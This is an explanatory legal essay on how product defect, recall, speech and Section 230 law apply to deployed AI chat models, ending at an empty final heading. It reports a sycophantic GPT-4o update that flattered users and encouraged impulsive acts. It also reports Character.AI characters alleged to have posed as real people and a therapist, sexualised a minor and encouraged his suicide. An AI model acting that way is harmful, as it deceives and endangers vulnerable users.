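# Applying Product Defect and Recall Law to Deployed AI Chat Models

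## What a deployed chat model is and what defect and recall law asks of a product

Product liability law determines when a product's maker or seller must pay for an injury the product caused. Recall law determines when a company must stop selling a dangerous product or take it back from people who already own it. Courts and legislatures developed both for physical goods such as cars, drugs and toys, but plaintiffs in the United States now rely on product liability law in suits over ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and Character.AI, a service for talking with invented characters. The European Union's 2024 AI Act expressly provides for the withdrawal and recall of AI systems.

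### The parts of a chat model

A chat model is an AI model that converses in text or speech, together with the instructions and filters its provider adds. The model's weights, a very large set of numbers, determine how it responds. Developers set these numbers through training rather than writing them by hand, so they can't remove an unwanted behavior the way a programmer deletes a faulty line of code. The instructions and filters are easier to change.

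| Part | What it does | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds to any text | New training, or a return to a saved earlier version |
| System prompt | Gives the model the provider's standing instructions before the user's words | Editing a text, within hours |
| Safety filter | Checks messages in a separate program, and can block, replace or escalate them | New settings within hours; longer if the filter itself needs training |
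| Memory | Keeps details from earlier conversations and feeds them into later ones | Deleting entries or switching the feature off, within hours |
| User interface | Carries the conversation, along with sign-up, notices and feedback buttons | An ordinary software update |

Engineers and regulators often use "model" more narrowly. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found no consistent distinction between a model and a system. Under their proposed definitions, a "model" is the weights and the architecture (the plan of calculations that uses the weights), and a chat model is a "system" because it adds other parts, including an interface.

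The distinction between a chat application and its underlying model has mattered in practice. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with the application rather than the model because the components around the model had drawn out the obscene replies. An order against a service can also leave the model's weights unchanged. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train it, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures, but Sun and colleagues point out that the disputed data may have remained in the model throughout.

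An episode at OpenAI in spring 2025 shows roughly how long the different kinds of change take. On April 24 and 25, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the system prompt late that Sunday night, which removed much of the effect. On Monday they started a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A rollback is quick because it reuses old weights, which also means it can only restore an earlier model, along with that model's faults.

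Making a new version takes more work. Staff start with a base model trained on a large body of text and tune it on examples of good answers. Then they have it write responses, score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Next, they run tests, have experts try the model, and run an experiment on a small number of users. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind in GPT-4o's first year or so.

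The parts also affect one another, which makes blame hard to place. OpenAI's early assessment was that a new training score, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had helped weaken the score that kept flattery in check. A few days earlier, an OpenAI employee had instead blamed a system prompt with unintended effects. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quoted the remark and published the old prompt, which included a line about adapting to the user over the course of the conversation. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made the flattery worse, but no evidence of a broad effect. Two people who used the same version on the same day may therefore have seen different behavior.

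How far a change reaches depends on where the weights are. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers and users reach it over the internet, so one edit can reach all of them within about a day. A developer of open weights publishes them for anyone to download, copy and run. Whoever downloads them chooses the system prompt and filter, or uses neither, and the developer cannot alter the copies. The AI Act covers both routes. Its recital 97, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lists direct download among the ways to put a model on the market, along with application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other companies' software use a hosted model. A company that builds an app on an API usually adds its own system prompt, so two firms control different parts of one chat model.

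### Negligence, strict liability and the kinds of defect

A person who sues in negligence must prove that the maker failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In the nineteenth century, American courts largely confined injured people to claims against whoever had sold them the product. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces how that changed. Early in the twentieth century, *MacPherson v. Buick* let the driver of a defective car sue the manufacturer and not only the dealer. By mid-century, with mass production, courts had begun to impose strict liability, under which the injured person must prove a defect and the resulting harm but not carelessness.

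Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes in a customer's face because of a hairline fracture in the glass. Under negligence, the customer has to find out what went wrong inside the bottling plant. Under strict liability, the customer only has to show that the bottle was fractured and that the fracture caused the injury. Courts defended strict liability by arguing that the manufacturer is better placed to test for such faults and can spread the cost through insurance or a slightly higher price.

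The older source for strict liability is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965. It applies to a business that sells a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user. The seller must pay for the physical harm the product causes, even if the seller took all possible care and the injured person bought nothing from it. The vast majority of states adopted section 402A, according to CALI's law-school casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*.

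A Restatement is a summary of judge-made law, not a statute. The American Law Institute (2025), a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, writes it mainly for courts, in the words a judge might use to announce a rule. Students learn that Restatements are "highly persuasive" but not binding (Balganesh, 2022, *Relying on Restatements*), and courts in every American jurisdiction cite them. The Institute treats its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* as superseding section 402A, but in *Tincher v. Omega Flex* the Pennsylvania Supreme Court declined to adopt the newer text, while granting that some of its principles had informed the decision. Anyone assessing an American claim therefore has to check which version the state follows.

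The American Law Institute has chosen another form for AI, a Principles project. *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Institute's Council approved in October 2024, starts from existing tort law. The Institute writes Principles mainly for legislatures, agencies and private actors, and for courts where an area is too new to have much settled law.

Section 2 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, from 1998, divides defects as follows:

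- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own intended design, however careful the maker was. The fractured bottle has one.
- A design defect is a danger in the design itself, which every unit shares. Under section 2 the question is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and whether the product is not reasonably safe without it.
- Failure to warn is the same idea applied to words: reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and their absence leaves the product not reasonably safe.

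Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. Design and warning claims require a judgment about reasonableness. Sharkey notes that most courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits in some form.

What an injured person has to prove depends on the type of defect they claim. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI reprints, a pickup truck hit two parked cars. The owner said the truck's rear axle assembly came apart before the collision, while Ford said the collision caused it to come apart. The jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded $215,380. The Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jurors that a manufacturing defect means a departure from Ford's specifications. Without that instruction, the jurors might have based their verdict on the truck's design, and a design claim in Texas requires proof of a safer alternative.

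### Paying for an injury and removing a danger

A lawsuit for damages determines who should pay for one past injury, while a recall is meant to protect everyone still exposed to a hazard and can come before anyone gets hurt. In July 2026 Panasonic recalled every unit of one toaster oven model, about 11,480 in the United States, because the power cord might lack sufficient insulation. CPSC's *Panasonic Recalls Electric Toaster Ovens Due to Shock and Fire Hazards* (2026), a notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, lists four tripped breakers or outlets, one oven that stopped working, and no fires or injuries.

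A recall does not require proof of a defect. Under CPSC's fast-track program, a company that reports a problem can start a recall within 20 working days. The agency's *How to Conduct a Recall* explains that staff in this program ordinarily make no finding on whether the product is defective.

A recall and a lawsuit over the same product can proceed at the same time. In September 2025 Sunbeam recalled about 1.29 million countertop ovens whose doors could swing shut on the user. CPSC's *Sunbeam Products Recalls More than One Million Oster French Door Countertop Ovens* (2025) cites 95 reports of burns and describes the remedy, a free clip that helps hold the doors open. Less than three weeks later, a proposed class action over the same ovens was filed in a federal court in Georgia. Bloomberg Law's *Sunbeam Accused of Avoiding Oster Air Fryer Burn Hazard Defect* (2025) reported that the suit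 brought claims under consumer law and for unjust enrichment, not for burn injuries, and criticized the recall as badly designed. Neither process replaces the other, because a clip doesn't compensate people who have already been burned, and compensating them wouldn't make other owners' ovens safer.

"Recall" has a narrower meaning in European law than in American usage. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the European Union's general law on consumer product safety, distinguishes withdrawal, which stops a product in the supply chain from reaching the market, from recall, which aims to get back a product consumers already have. CPSC staff call any corrective action a recall, including a refund, replacement, repair or public notice, because the public and the media respond more readily to that word.

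### A faulty toaster and a faulty chat model

Some of the D126T toasters that Toastmaster made in 1989 had a bad switch that could leave the heating element on after the toast was done. If those switches fell short of Toastmaster's own specification, the toasters had a manufacturing defect. If every switch met the specification, but the design lacked a second cut-off that Toastmaster could have added cheaply, every unit would have a design defect.

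A warning would be a label telling owners to unplug the toaster after use. Wrong instructions can be a hazard on their own. In 2026 the CPSC published a recall of Wyze security cameras because errors in the assembly instructions could lead buyers to puncture the battery.

A withdrawal covers toasters that have not yet reached consumers. The factory stops making them and shops stop selling them, both of which are steps on CPSC's *Recall Checklist*. A recall covers toasters people already own, and it depends on the owners. Toastmaster offered a new toaster for each one returned. A year later, 7 percent of a possible 8,857 had come back, according to CPSC's *Low return rate prompts second notice* (1991). The remedy can also be a refund. When Applica recalled 2.1 million Black & Decker toasters with much the same hazard, after nine reports of fires, the CPSC told owners to unplug them and call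 for their money back. In a repair, the owner keeps the toaster and gets a new switch. The checklist also includes testing the repair and redesigning future production.

For a chat model the counterparts would be these:

- A design defect would be a dangerous tendency that the provider's choices about training, system prompt or safety filter build into the version everyone uses, such as a readiness to endorse delusions.
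- A warning would be a notice, at sign-up or during the conversation, that names the danger and tells the user how to avoid it.
- A withdrawal would stop further supply, for instance by closing a version to new users or taking the weights off a download page.
- A recall would reach existing users, by disabling the version they have or, with open weights, by asking everyone who holds a copy to delete it.
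- A repair would be a patch, a change to the weights, system prompt or safety filter that is meant to remove the fault while the service continues.

For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall are nearly the same, because the provider can do both by switching off one version and no owner has to return anything. Open weights bring back Toastmaster's problem of tracing owners in a harder form, since anyone can copy a downloaded file again and the new holder can't be traced by serial number. The manufacturing defect category is hard to apply because copies of the weights are normally identical. The nearest equivalent to a single fractured bottle may be a corrupted file on one server.

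### The order of decisions

A court first decides whether the chat model is a product. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, observe that software has features of both a product and a service, and harm from a service usually leads to a negligence inquiry. The model's output may also count as protected speech. If product law does apply, the parties have to establish which version produced the harmful conversation, because a defect in April's version proves little about June's. The injured person then has to show that this version was badly designed, malfunctioned in a way nobody can trace to a design choice, or lacked a needed warning, and that the defect caused the injury.

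An authority considering a recall can act without proving that link for any one person. It must establish that it has the power to order the model off the market, then choose between withdrawal, replacement and a patch. Once the provider has acted, someone still has to test whether the fault is gone.

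## Deciding whether a chat model is a product or protected speech

A company sued in the United States over its chat model can raise three defenses before anyone examines whether the model was safe. It can argue that the model is a service or a source of information, not a product. It can argue that the model's replies are speech, which the First Amendment protects from government restriction, including court-awarded damages. It can also rely on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields online services from liability for content that others supply. If the product argument succeeds, it ends only the product claims, and the plaintiff can still sue for negligence. The other two defenses can end the negligence claim as well.

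### Tangible goods and information

Section 19(a) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption." Other things, such as electricity and real estate, count if their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible goods. The older section 402A gives examples, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but no definition. Someone who uses a hosted model receives nothing tangible, so an American plaintiff usually has to argue by analogy. The European Union's new product liability directive lists software as a product, so plaintiffs suing under it don't need that argument.

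Courts have long been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick and eat wild mushrooms. They sued the publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book, and lost on every claim. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas and expression, which are not. The judges feared that strict liability for ideas would discourage people from sharing them. The plaintiffs proposed a narrower rule, limited to books that teach a dangerous activity, but the judges found no workable way to separate those books from others.

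The plaintiffs had a stronger argument when they compared the mushroom guide to aeronautical charts, which several courts had treated as products. In one of those cases, *Fluor v. Jeppesen*, a California court considered a chart that failed to show the highest land around a landing site, contrary to its own design standards. The Ninth Circuit accepted the chart cases but distinguished them. It considered a chart a highly technical tool, like a compass, which can injure someone by leading them over a cliff as well as by exploding in their hand. It saw the mushroom guide as more like a book about how to use a compass. The court added that software might also count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

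A chat model can resemble a product or protected speech, depending on the conversation. If a user asks it to adjust a drug dose for body weight and it returns the wrong number, it works much like a chart. If it plays a character or discusses grief, it is closer to a book, although no human wrote the reply. The publisher in *Winter* was also not liable for negligence, because publishers have no duty to check their books' accuracy. That reasoning helps a chat model's provider less, because the provider trained the model that composed the text.

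A federal appeals court has also held that an algorithm that gives advice is not a product. *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020) concerned the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that estimates whether a defendant awaiting trial will abscond or endanger the public. A New Jersey court had released a man who, days later, allegedly murdered June Rodgers's son, and she sued the foundation responsible for the formula. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, reasoned that nobody distributed the formula commercially and that it was neither tangible property nor analogous to it. The judges agreed with the trial court that information, guidance and recommendations are not products, and that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise serious First Amendment concerns.

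Providers can cite *Rodgers* as the closest appellate decision on an algorithm, but it is weak authority. The opinion is four pages long and not binding precedent, and Rodgers did not contest the finding on commercial distribution. A companion app with a monthly subscription is also more commercial than a scoring formula for courts.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The main American ruling on a chat model is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case at the outset. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. The facts below are therefore the account of the plaintiff, Megan Garcia, which no court has tested.

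Before founding Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked on a conversational model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release LaMDA publicly, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two men left and launched Character.AI about a year later. Google supplied cloud computing from 2023, and in August 2024 the companies announced a $2.7 billion licensing deal, under which Google rehired both founders.

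Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, started using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. The app was then rated for ages 12 and over. Its characters imitated human habits such as stuttering and saying "uhm," and many insisted they were real people when asked. Sewell talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, and these conversations became romantic and sexual. He also talked with a character described as a licensed therapist. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. A human therapist, who did not know about the app, diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and wrote to a character that he could "come home" to her. The character encouraged him to, and he killed himself moments later.

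Florida follows section 402A, which does not define a product, so Judge Conway looked at the purpose of strict liability and at decisions from other courts, as Florida's Supreme Court does before it extends the doctrine. That court had already extended it to injured bystanders and to companies that lease out goods. Other courts had distinguished the ideas in a film or game from the object that carries them, and a Florida trial court applied the same distinction to an app in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022). A driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft had hit the plaintiff, who argued that the app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea it expressed.

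In her complaint, Garcia challenged both the app's content and its design. The content allegations concerned the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. The design allegations were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no mechanism for reporting problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and offered no way to exclude indecent content. Judge Conway held that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. She let the product claims go ahead because, in her view, the alleged design defects made the harmful conversations possible.

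That last step is the weakest in the ruling. Every sentence a chat model produces depends on the model's design, so a plaintiff could recast almost any complaint about its words as a complaint about its design. Judge Conway did not say where the limit is.

Garcia's negligence claim survived because she alleged that the defendants, by releasing the app, had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. Florida law can impose a duty of care on that basis whether or not the app is a product. Judge Conway also allowed Garcia to proceed with claims for failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment, and with a claim based on a Florida criminal statute about sexual material and minors. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

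Google remained a defendant as the alleged maker of a component. A component maker can be liable if it supplies a defective part, or if it plays a substantial role in integrating a part into a product's design and that integration makes the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying model and the computing power without which Character.AI would not exist. Judge Conway allowed the claim to proceed on that basis, but noted that it would not be enough if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. A provider that tailors a model to another company's app may therefore face a product claim over an app it does not run.

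### The First Amendment ruling in Garcia

Character Technologies argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the characters' words. Judge Conway allowed the company to assert that right on its users' behalf, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor assert the rights of customers whom a state law had barred from buying beer. The company still had to show that the characters' words were speech under the First Amendment.

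Here the defendants relied on comparisons. The Supreme Court has protected video games, whose characters also talk to players, and the choices social media companies make about which posts to carry. Judge Conway replied that the comparison has to identify what the media have in common. Video games earned protection because they communicate ideas through dialogue, plot and music, as books and films do. The defendants, she wrote, had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech." (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model that generates a chat model's text.)

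Judge Conway drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about content moderation. If a platform's owners write an algorithm that deletes posts supporting some political position, the algorithm carries out their own choice to exclude a message. Justice Barrett asked whether any human has made an expressive choice when the owners instead tell an AI tool to remove whatever is "hateful" and leave it to determine what that means. Judge Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to that of the AI tool, and was not prepared to treat it as speech "at this stage."

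Some accounts make this conclusion broader than it is. Judge Conway declined to dismiss the case on the defendants' speech argument, which left them free to raise it again with evidence, and she held only that Garcia had alleged enough against Google. *Judge* (2025), from the legal news service Mealey's, reported that the outputs "are not protected speech" and that Google's involvement made it liable, neither of which she decided. Accounts of the product ruling also vary. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats *Garcia* as confirmation that courts are extending a design-centered analysis to standalone AI systems. *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?*, from the law firm Winston & Strawn, is closer to the text of the order and keeps the condition that the defect must lie in the app's design.

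Free-speech advocates objected to the ruling. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) called the court's analysis cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) asked for an immediate appeal, arguing that delay would discourage expression and that early decisions about a new medium tend to shape later ones. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also argued that the judge was wrong. The critics have a reasonable point about listeners. A person can learn from a chat model's explanation of a tax rule or a religious doctrine whether or not anyone intended that explanation, and a ban on such answers would restrict what people can read. But a right to receive information does not automatically excuse a company whose app tells a 14-year-old that it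 is a licensed therapist.

Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or show good cause to reopen it. The companies also agreed to settle related suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) described the deals as agreements "in principle." No jury heard Garcia's evidence, and the order remains a trial judge's preliminary ruling under Florida law. Other courts may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

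### The split over social media

The litigation over social media, in which thousands of plaintiffs allege that Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat harmed young users, is the best guide to how other judges may treat chat models. Within weeks of each other, two California courts reached different conclusions about whether such platforms are products.

In a November 2023 ruling, the federal judge in charge of the nationwide cases examined the allegedly defective features one at a time instead of asking whether a platform as a whole is a product. She asked whether each feature resembled tangible property or was closer to ideas and content. According to the *Garcia* order's summary of the decision, the alleged defects in how the platforms functioned could support product claims. Law360's *Teens' Social Media Addiction Claims Partly Dismissed In Products Liability MDL* (2023) reported that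 she also granted the companies' motions in part.

In state court, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court ruled in October 2023 that social media platforms are not products under product liability law. She dismissed the product liability claims but let negligence claims continue against all the companies, along with a claim that Meta, the owner of Instagram, had fraudulently concealed dangers. A later decision in the same litigation, *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024), restates the outcome. Judge Kuhl found that neither the First Amendment nor Section 230 barred the negligence claims.

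Her ruling determined what the first jury could decide. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child. TikTok and Snap settled before trial, and on March 25, 2026, the jury found against both remaining companies. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta asked whether the company was negligent in the design or operation of Instagram, whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., and whether a reasonable platform operator would have warned users of the danger. It did not ask whether Instagram was a defective product, and SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which favors extending product law to social media, confirms that the product claims never reached the jury.

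The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was 70 percent and Google's 30 percent, according to Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. Judge Kuhl refused to order a new trial on June 9, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Both companies appealed in July and were to set out their arguments in later filings, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

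The verdict shows that a plaintiff can win a case about harmful software design without relying on product liability. It does not establish that software is a product, and a jury verdict binds no other court. Product status may make only a modest difference to a design claim, since reasonableness matters in both negligence and product liability. It matters more when the plaintiff cannot show carelessness or wants to sue a seller that had no part in the design.

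Negligence claims also have limits. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health. A company may owe a duty to the young person who used its platform but not to the school that later had to pay for counselors.

### Section 230 and text the model writes itself

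Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider." If someone posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the person who wrote it but generally can't sue Meta for carrying it. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information. A service can therefore lose the protection by helping to create the harmful material.

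In the social media trial, the two sides disagreed about where other people's content ends and the platform's design begins. According to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP, Meta argued after the verdict that K.G.M.'s addiction came from other users' messages, likes and photos, and that the disputed features merely helped publish them. The court had told jurors they could hold the companies liable only for harm from the design or operation of the platforms. AEI's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict Is Troubling* quotes those instructions and objects that the plaintiff's lawyers had found a way around both Section 230 and the First Amendment. Judge Kuhl rejected both defenses again in June, and MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) reported that she found ample evidence for the verdict.

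A chat model's provider has a weaker defense under Section 230, because no other user wrote the reply. Character.AI's model composed the answers to Sewell's messages, and the provider chose the model's training, system prompt and filters, so it is at least partly responsible for creating the text. Judge Conway's order dealt with the First Amendment and the meaning of "product", not with Section 230.

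Some replies are harder to classify. A chat model with web search may quote a false statement from someone else's page. A provider could argue that the page's author supplied the information, although the argument is weaker if the model paraphrases the page, combines it with others or adds a false detail. Users also create many of the characters on Character.AI by writing a name and a description. Garcia alleged that these characters still rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. If that is right, a user who writes a two-line description has not written the conversation that follows. A provider might also argue that its model learned from text by millions of other people. That would be a very broad reading of the statute, since newspaper columnists also learn to write from other people's text.

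### Testing the line between design and expression

Section 230 may therefore protect a chat model's provider less than it protects a social media company. If so, courts would have to rely more on Judge Conway's distinction between an app's design and its expression. That distinction is easy to apply to some complaints but very hard with others.

A complaint that an app let a 14-year-old sign up without checking his age should usually count as a complaint about design. A court can assess the sign-up process without reading any conversations, and an age check would work the same way whatever the characters talked about. Judge Conway listed the missing check among Garcia's design allegations. She also cited the recommendation in *T.V. v. Grindr* (2024), a Florida federal case, which treated a dating app's lack of age detection as a design choice. That recommendation carries limited weight because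 the parties ended the case before the judge had acted on it. The provider can still argue that age checks burden adults who want to use the app anonymously, but that is an objection to a particular remedy and doesn't make the sign-up process speech.

A flattering tone is harder to classify. It resembles a design feature because it runs through conversations on every subject, results from the provider's training and instructions, and can be changed by the provider for everyone at once. OpenAI did so when it withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Judge Conway's treatment of stuttering and "uhm" as design also supports the plaintiff, since those are manners of speaking. On the other hand, tone exists only in the words, so a court can't find flattery in a chat model without reading its replies. A court can judge endless scroll without looking at the posts, and LexBlog quotes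 a ruling in K.G.M.'s case that relied on this, reasoning that the alleged harm came from features that affected how she used the platforms "regardless of the nature of the third-party content viewed."

Evidence about tone can also help both sides. If an internal document shows that staff deliberately made the model warm and agreeable, it strengthens the plaintiff's case that the company chose a dangerous design. It also helps the company answer Justice Barrett's question, because it shows that human beings chose how the model would address people. If the flattery was instead an unintended result of training on users' thumbs-up clicks, the company has a weaker claim to have expressed anything, and the plaintiff has a harder time showing that anyone decided to flatter. A court could avoid this problem by asking whether the company can reduce the danger without suppressing any particular opinion.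 Teaching a model not to endorse a user's delusions might pass that test more easily than teaching it to avoid praise altogether.

A complaint about one harmful sentence is the closest to *Winter*. Suppose a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, and the complaint is that the sentence was false. A court that follows *Winter* would probably treat this as a claim about information. Judge Conway likewise counted the characters' remarks about suicide as content. The plaintiff's lawyer would try to recast the complaint as a design claim by asking why the model answers such questions from memory, or why no safety filter caught the reply. That may describe the fault fairly if the model makes the same mistake repeatedly, or if the provider had a working filter and left it off. But if the sentence is the only evidence of a bad design, the design claim adds little to the claim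 about the words.

Someone can be liable for a sentence even if a court classifies it as expression. The Ninth Circuit named libel, misrepresentation and negligence among the doctrines that can apply to words, though it rejected the mushroom hunters' negligence claim. Like Garcia's suit, many of the suits against OpenAI combine product and negligence claims so that the case can continue if the judge rejects one.

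### Models that nobody sold or distributed

A model can also fall outside product law because of how it reached its user. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, has pointed out that product liability applies to the sale or distribution of a product. It therefore does not cover some of the ways an AI model can cause harm, such as when thieves steal the weights, a developer uses the model internally without releasing it, or a developer gives the weights away.

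A model can be a product even if its developer doesn't charge for it. Character.AI was free except for its premium features, and Judge Conway did not treat that as an obstacle. The Restatement also covers companies that provide a product to promote other commercial activity, such as a manufacturer that hands out free samples. By that reasoning, a company that publishes open weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service may be distributing a product. A university group that posts weights for other researchers probably isn't, and could cite the finding in *Rodgers* that nobody had distributed the risk formula commercially.

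Stolen models are further outside the definition. If intruders copy a developer's weights and use them to defraud people, the developer neither sold nor distributed the copy that did the harm. The victims would have to argue that the developer was negligent in securing the weights. A similar problem arises when a company runs an unreleased model on its own computers, perhaps to write software or manage accounts, and the model damages an outsider's systems. The outsider can sue the company for operating the model carelessly, but product law was built for goods that have left the maker's possession.

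A developer can therefore avoid product liability for a dangerous model. A negligence claim does not require a sale, and Florida's rule about foreseeable risks could in principle cover all these cases. But the person harmed has to show what reasonable care required, which may be difficult if only the developer's staff know how it guarded or supervised the model.

### Bills that would classify AI as a product

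Legislation could resolve the product question faster than a series of lawsuits that end in settlements. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue when one causes harm. A plaintiff could bring claims over defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties, or a system that was unreasonably dangerous when sold. A company that deploys someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused it. A plaintiff's ability to bring a product claim would no longer depend on whether a judge in their state preferred the approach in *Garcia* or Judge Kuhl's.

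Opponents of strict liability would prefer that courts leave the question open or decide that a chat model is not a product. John McGinnis, a Northwestern University law professor quoted in JURIST, argues that courts cannot weigh all the consequences of liability without fault, and that such liability could deter companies from deploying systems whose benefits outweigh their harms. This objection is weaker against design defect claims, where liability is not fully strict.

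Congress can define an AI system as a product and amend Section 230 by statute, but it cannot remove the First Amendment defense that way. If courts eventually decide that a chat model's output is protected speech, a company could still raise that defense against a claim under such a statute, and judges would still have to separate design from expression.

The Senate referred the AI LEAD Act to its Judiciary Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill in July 2026 that would also settle the matter by statute. A model bill is a draft for legislators to adopt or adapt, and it has no legal force until a legislature enacts it.

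## Fixing which version did the harm and when its safety is judged

A court that treats a chat model as a product still has to decide which version to judge. American defect law judges goods as they were when they left the seller. Under section 2 of the Restatement (Third), the defect must have existed "at the time of sale or distribution," and section 402A of the Restatement (Second) covers only products that reach the user without substantial change. These rules work well for a toaster, because the one that caught fire is, apart from wear, the one that left the factory, and an engineer can take it apart. A hosted model stays with its provider, which supplies it anew in every conversation and may change it several times between the day someone signs up and the day that person is hurt.

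### Reconstructing the version

An investigator who wants to know what an injured person was talking to needs the following records, which may be in several hands.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of the weights | The provider; for open weights, anyone with a copy | How the model behaves when someone runs it again |
| System prompt | The provider, or the company that built the app | Whether an instruction encouraged the reply |
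| Filter settings, and the filter's own version | Whoever runs the filter | Whether the filter missed the message or let it through as configured |
| User memory | The provider; the user may see part of it | Whether the model drew on earlier conversations |
| Conversation log | The provider, and the user unless one of them deleted it | What the model actually wrote |

The log is most useful if the provider stamps each reply with the version of every other part. The provider can do this easily with a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. With open weights, a hash also lets an investigator check that the copy on someone's laptop matches the one the developer published. Without stamps, the parties have to infer the version from the date, which can fail. While OpenAI was releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update on April 24 and 25, 2025,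 two people chatting in the same minute could have been using different weights.

Some APIs let a developer request a dated snapshot, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, instead of the newest version. The date identifies only the model, and the company that built the app may have changed its system prompt while using the same snapshot.

Records also disappear routinely, because users delete chats and providers erase the deleted chats on a schedule. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in the *New York Times* copyright suit ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. An injured person's lawyer will usually start with a letter telling the provider to preserve the account. In federal court, the duty to preserve begins once a party can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. If a company then carelessly loses electronic records that nobody can replace, Rule 37(e) of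 the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to offset the harm to the other side's case. The judge must find that the company meant to deprive the other side of the records before telling jurors to assume they were unfavorable to the company.

When a provider retires a version, as OpenAI has done with GPT-4o in ChatGPT, outside experts can no longer test it as users experienced it. The provider may still have the weights. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. If a provider deletes the weights, it probably can't rebuild them exactly, even from the same data, because training involves random choices. The case then has to rest on logs and any earlier tests.

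### Why a rerun may give a different answer

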